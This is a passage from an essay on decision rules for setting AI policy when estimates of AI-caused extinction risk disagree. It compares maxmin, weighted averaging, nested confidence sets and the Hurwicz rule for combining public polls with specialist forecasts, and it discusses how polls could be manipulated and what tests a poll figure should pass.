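If the superforecasters are the only other source, the public's figure determines the policy. But the 2% and the 1 in 30 million come from the same sample, so whether the government restricted AI would depend on the response format.

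Once the range includes the experts' 3%, adding any of the public's figures doesn't change the choice. The 15% still raises the amount the government would sacrifice for restriction. Since restriction halves the risk, it is worth at most 15 units when the upper bound is 3%, and at most 75 units when the upper bound is 15%.

This rule requires the public's median to be a credible estimate that doesn't just repeat the other sources. It also ignores how many sources agree. Crès, Gilboa and Vieille (2010), in *Aggregation of Multiple Prior Opinions*, give an example in which nine experts put a probability at 40% and one puts it at 10%. The range runs from 10% to 40%, as it would if nine experts had said 10% and one had said 40%. Likewise, one poll at 15% would set the upper bound even if nine groups of specialists had said 0.38%.

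Keeping only what the sources agree on can create false precision. Suppose the superforecasters considered anything from 0.1% to 1% plausible, and the experts anything from 1% to 10%. The only figure in both ranges is 1%, so the government would be certain that the probability was 1% even though neither group was. Crès and colleagues reject this method because the uncertainty about which expert to trust would cancel out the experts' own uncertainty.

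### Giving the public a small weight

Averaging limits the influence of any one source. If s is the specialists' figure and w is the public's weight, the combined probability is

p = (1 − w)s + wm

A weighted average with 90% on the superforecasters' 0.38% and 10% on the public's median is 1.84% if that median is 15%, and 0.54% if it is 2%. The government restricts AI in the first case and continues in the second, so the policy still depends on which survey is used. The government restricts AI at any public weight above 4.2% if the median is 15%, but only above 38% if it is 2%.

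Crès and colleagues suggest interpreting such a weight as the chance that the source has the right probability, assuming that exactly one source does. A government that gives the public a weight of 10% should therefore believe there is a one in ten chance that the public is right and the superforecasters are wrong. That weight may be too high, given the public's forecasting record.

The calculation above adds up weighted probabilities, but a government could instead take a weighted geometric average of the odds, which gives less influence to a figure far above the others. With the same weights and a public median of 15%, the result is then 0.56% instead of 1.84%, and the government continues.

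Another problem with averaging is that the result depends on whether the government averages before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose it finds evidence that is five times as likely if extinction is coming as if it is not. If it averages first and then updates, 1.84% becomes 8.6%. If it updates each source's figure first and then averages them with the same weights, it gets 6.4%. The results match only if the government also raises the public's weight to about 15%, because the public's higher estimate made the evidence less surprising.

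A range doesn't depend on whether the government combines the sources before or after updating on the evidence. In both cases, it runs from 1.9% to 47%. The philosophers Rush Stewart and Ignacio Ojea Quintana examined properties like this in 2018, and *Aggregating Probabilistic Judgments* (2019) mentions the argument that sets of probabilities are better models of a rational consensus.

Crès and colleagues propose a compromise between a single average and the full range. The decision-maker chooses a set Λ of acceptable weightings and keeps every average they produce:

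C = { Σ λᵢpᵢ : λ ∈ Λ }

Here pᵢ is the figure from source i and λᵢ is its weight. The range runs from the lowest figure to the highest if every weighting is acceptable, and narrows to a single average if only one is. If the public's weight can be anything from 0 to 10%, the range is 0.38% to 1.84% with a public median of 15%, and 0.38% to 0.54% with a median of 2%. Even a public median below 0.38% can't reduce the upper bound below 0.38%, because the public's weight can be zero.

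This rule has a strong theoretical justification. Hill (2012), in *Unanimity and the aggregation of multiple prior opinions*, assumes that the experts and the decision-maker all use maxmin and value outcomes in the same way, and that the decision-maker's valuation of an option depends only on the experts' valuations of it. Under these conditions, applying a set of weights is the only method that always respects the experts' unanimous preferences. But the result doesn't determine the weights, so a government must still decide how far to trust the public.

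The most serious objection to averaging is that a source may deserve different weights on different questions. Hill (2026), in *Confidence, aggregation and decision*, gives the example of a central bank committee considering an interest rate rise, where Laura specialises in the labour market and Ray in real estate.

| | Limited effect on labour market | Limited effect on real estate | Limited effect on both |
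|---|---|---|---|
| Laura | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Ray | 10% | 90% | 9% |

Laura and Ray both put the probability of a limited effect on both markets at 9%, so any average of their estimates is also 9%. They agree only because their large disagreements about the two markets happen to cancel out, which economists call spurious unanimity. If the committee followed Laura on labour and Ray on real estate, and treated the two as independent, the probability would be 81%.

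The same could happen with AI. One group might think dangerous AI has a 20% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of killing everyone if it does, while another might reverse those figures. Both would put extinction at 2%, but their agreement would do little to confirm it. A single weight for the public's answers also can't reflect that people may know more about how carelessly their workplaces use AI than about how fast it will improve.

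Hill's solution is to record how much confidence each person's judgement deserves on each question. The group sets aside low-confidence judgements until the remaining ones are consistent.

### Ranking sets by confidence

Confidence can also determine which figures a government uses for a particular decision. Hill (2019), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, replaces the single set of probabilities with several nested sets:

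C₁ ⊆ C₂ ⊆ C₃

He compares them to a scientific community with leading scientists at the centre, then all professors, then all active researchers and finally everybody in the field. A statement that holds throughout a larger set deserves more confidence because more people accept it.

Hill's guiding principle is that a belief needs more confidence to play a role when the stakes are higher. A function D assigns each option f a set according to its stakes, and the maxmin version of the rule values the option at

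V(f) = min { E_P[u(f)] : P ∈ D(f) }

Someone who doesn't know an urn's composition could use a single best guess for a $1 bet, but consider every possible composition for a $1 billion bet.

For AI, the sets might look like this. The last column shows the most that a maxmin government would pay to halve the risk.

| Set | Sources | Range | Highest acceptable cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner | Superforecasters | 0.38% | 1.9 units |
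| Middle | Superforecasters and experts | 0.38% to 3% | 15 units |
| Outer | Superforecasters, experts and public polls | 1 in 30 million to 15% | 75 units |

This rule uses the least reliable source for the most important decisions, but it doesn't require the government to trust the poll's 15%. Including that figure means the government isn't confident enough in its other sources to rely on the claim that the probability is below 15%. Justifying the rule therefore requires a reason why a poll should weaken that confidence, and a survey of people who know little about AI may not provide one.

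Restriction costs 5 units in the example policy, so the middle set already justifies it. The poll would change the decision only if restriction cost between 15 and 75 units.

The rule also requires a way to measure stakes, which is hard when extinction is involved. If the stakes depend on the worst possible outcome, every decision about AI extinction belongs in the outer set, so the poll always enters the range and ranking the sets makes no difference.

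If the stakes instead depend on how much a decision could change the risk, the government may reject low-cost safeguards. Suppose a requirement to report AI incidents would cost 0.05 units and cut the risk by 1% of its current level. The requirement would be worthwhile if the probability of extinction were above 0.5%. Because it would change the risk so little, the government judges it with the inner set, where the probability is 0.38%, and rejects it. Yet the government might use the outer set to justify a restriction costing almost 75 units, even though reporting would cost about one-thirtieth as much for a given reduction in risk.

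Hill's approach also works with other decision rules, under which high stakes can have the opposite effect. A conservative government would become less willing to restrict AI as the stakes rose, because the 1 in 30 million figure in the outer set would always rule out restrictions.

Hill separates beliefs from values. The nested sets represent beliefs, while D reflects how cautious the decision-maker is. The public could therefore help choose how high the stakes must be before the government uses a wider set, even if the sets include no poll figures.

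### Letting the public choose the degree of caution

The last rule keeps all poll figures out of the range and lets citizens decide how much the worst case should count. Around 1950, the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a rule that mixes the worst and best cases:

V(f) = α × worst case + (1 − α) × best case

Here α is the weight on the worst case. If the range runs from l to u, restricting AI in the example policy is better when

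αu + (1 − α)l > 1%

The government uses the left-hand side as the probability when making its decision. If the weight α is 100%, the rule is maxmin and only the upper bound matters, but at any lower weight the lower bound matters too. The table compares the specialists' range with one whose lower bound is 1 in 30 million, which is practically zero.

| Weight on worst case | Range 0.38% to 3% | Range 1 in 30 million to 3% |
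|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.90%, continue | 0.60%, continue |
| 25% | 1.04%, restrict | 0.75%, continue |
| 50% | 1.69%, restrict | 1.50%, restrict |
| 100% | 3.00%, restrict | 3.00%, restrict |

With a weight of 25% on the worst case, lowering the bottom of the range changes the decision even though the top stays at 3%. So a government that uses this mixed rule can't include low poll figures on the assumption that they do no harm. But a low figure can reduce the government's working probability by at most 0.29 percentage points here, because the lower bound is already close to zero. Adding a figure of 15% would raise the working probability by 3 points.

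A pollster or citizens' assembly could infer the weight people prefer from their policy choices, without asking them to use the formula. Participants would learn the specialists' range and the cost of restriction, and then choose a policy. Someone who chooses restriction if the range is 0.38% to 3%, but not if it is practically zero to 3%, puts a weight of between 24% and 33% on the worst case.

People may also want to be more cautious about some kinds of uncertainty than others. Gajdos and Vergnaud (2009), in *Decisions with conflicting and imprecise information*, compare two situations. In the first, one expert gives a probability of 25% and another gives 75%. In the second, both say the probability lies between 25% and 75%. Rules that use only the lowest and highest figures treat these situations alike, but experiments with students and professional actuaries suggest people dislike disagreement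 between experts more than shared imprecision.

Gajdos and Vergnaud's model measures dislike of disagreement and dislike of imprecision separately, each on a scale from 0 to 1. In simple cases, 0 means using the middle of the range and 1 means using its worst end. Suppose citizens choose 0.5 for disagreement and 0.2 for imprecision. If one group says 0.1% and another says 1.5%, the government uses 1.15% and restricts. If both groups say the probability is between 0.1% and 1.5%, the government uses 0.94% and continues. Applying maxmin to the full range corresponds to choosing 1 on both scales, which citizens may not want.

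Some other ways of expressing caution lead to contradictions, as Stefánsson (2018) shows in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*. He notes that most people accept some increase in catastrophic risk for enough benefit. They support AI research, for instance, because it promises fewer traffic deaths and better medical diagnoses. A precautionary rule that allows such trade-offs must ignore either small differences in risk or risks below some threshold, and contradictions arise in both cases.

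Suppose citizens tell the government to ignore differences in extinction risk below 0.5 percentage points. Plan A has a risk of 0.1%, plan B 0.5% and plan C 0.9%, and each brings more growth than the one before. The government prefers B to A and C to B, because it ignores the 0.4-point differences in risk and chooses the plan with more growth. But the difference between A and C is 0.8 points, so it prefers A to C, which makes its preferences circular.

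If citizens instead tell the government to ignore any risk below 1%, it might approve two AI projects that each carry a 0.6% risk, although together they carry a risk of about 1.2%. Stefánsson concludes that a government following such a rule can't assess policies one at a time and can't feasibly assess them all at once. The mixed rule avoids the circle because it gives each option a single value. Letting citizens choose the weight on the worst case is therefore better than asking them which risks are small enough to ignore.

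This rule assumes that specialists can supply a trustworthy range and that citizens accept it when they choose. The second assumption may fail, because someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 15% may not believe the specialists and may demand a high weight on the worst case for that reason. Their own estimate would then still influence the policy. To detect this, a pollster could randomly assign participants different ranges and also ask for their own estimates. If people with higher estimates demanded more caution whichever range they saw, their beliefs might be affecting their answers. But they might instead care more about extinction, so the pollster would also have to ask participants how bad they think it would be.

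### Who can control the upper bound

When a single high figure can change a policy, campaigners have a reason to produce one. The table shows what would make the government restrict AI if it started with only the superforecasters' 0.38%. Every case uses maxmin except the average, which gives a single probability.

| Rule | What would lead to restriction |
|---|---|
| Admit every answer | One respondent above 1% |
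| Add the public's median | A median above 1% |
| Give the public a 10% weight | A median above about 6.6% |
| Rank sets by confidence | A median above 1%, if the stakes call for the outer set |
| Keep poll figures out | No poll figure |

If the government includes every answer in the range, anyone who wants AI restricted can manipulate the result by answering 100%. Using the median protects against a few such respondents, but not against a sponsor who chooses the wording. Suppose a sponsor has a 30% chance of getting a median above 1% with any one version of the question. If the results are independent, trying five versions raises the chance of at least one such median to 83%, and the sponsor can publish only that result.

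Under maxmin, opponents of restriction gain nothing from a low figure, so they would do better to keep polls out of the range or persuade the government to average its sources. With a conservative government, the incentives are reversed.

Keeping poll figures out of the range doesn't remove the incentive to manipulate polls. A sponsor could still word a question about caution so that almost everyone chose "better safe than sorry". With a specialist range of 0.38% to 3%, a weight above 24% on the worst case is enough for restriction. But even a weight of 100% can't raise the government's working probability above 3%, so the sponsor has much less room than under a rule that admits poll figures.

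A government that accepts polls as evidence for the range could reduce manipulation by requiring sponsors to register their questions in advance and publish every result. It could also combine all eligible polls into one public figure, so that sponsors couldn't get more chances to set the upper bound by commissioning more polls.

### Tests for a poll figure

A government could also require a poll figure to pass three tests before using it.

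A poll question should state a deadline and define extinction in the way the decision requires. Politico's poll on whether AI would destroy humanity doesn't meet the first requirement because it had no time limit. The Forecasting Research Institute's 35% figure for a deadly or costly AI event doesn't meet the second because such an event is far smaller than extinction.

Respondents may not apply a definition even when it is precise. The 2022 tournament's limit of 5,000 survivors means losing 99.99994% of humanity. In a comment on *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, Vasco Grilo guesses that many forecasters were thinking of losses between 99% and 99.99%. Pollsters could check this by asking separately about several levels of loss.

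The question should also specify which policy to assume. The example requires the probability of extinction if AI development continues, but a respondent asked only about extinction by 2100 may assume that governments will intervene. The institute recommends asking forecasters how likely an outcome is under a particular policy.

The medians from percentage answers and from "1 in X" answers should at least fall on the same side of the threshold for the decision. The tournament's public figures of 2% and 1 in 30 million fall on opposite sides of the threshold for the example policy.

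Differences between very small figures matter less here. According to the institute, some advocates of precaution argue that if forecasters can't distinguish 0.000001% from 0.001%, governments should treat the lower figure as the higher one. Doing so would change nothing in the example, since both figures are far below the 1% threshold, but it could matter a great deal for a policy with a much lower threshold.

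A poll should be repeatable, so that a different pollster who asks the same question of a new sample from the same population gets a similar median. The first pollster should also ask some of the original respondents again, to check for non-attitudes, which are answers from people who have no real opinion on the question.

No published public estimate of the probability of AI-caused extinction seems to have passed all three tests. A figure that passed them would be stable enough to consider but could still be inaccurate.

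The government should apply the same tests to specialists' figures, or it would be holding the public to a stricter standard. Suppose the superforecasters' 0.38% stayed about the same in the "1 in X" format but the experts' 3% fell below 1%. The government would then have to drop the 3%, and under maxmin it would let AI development continue.
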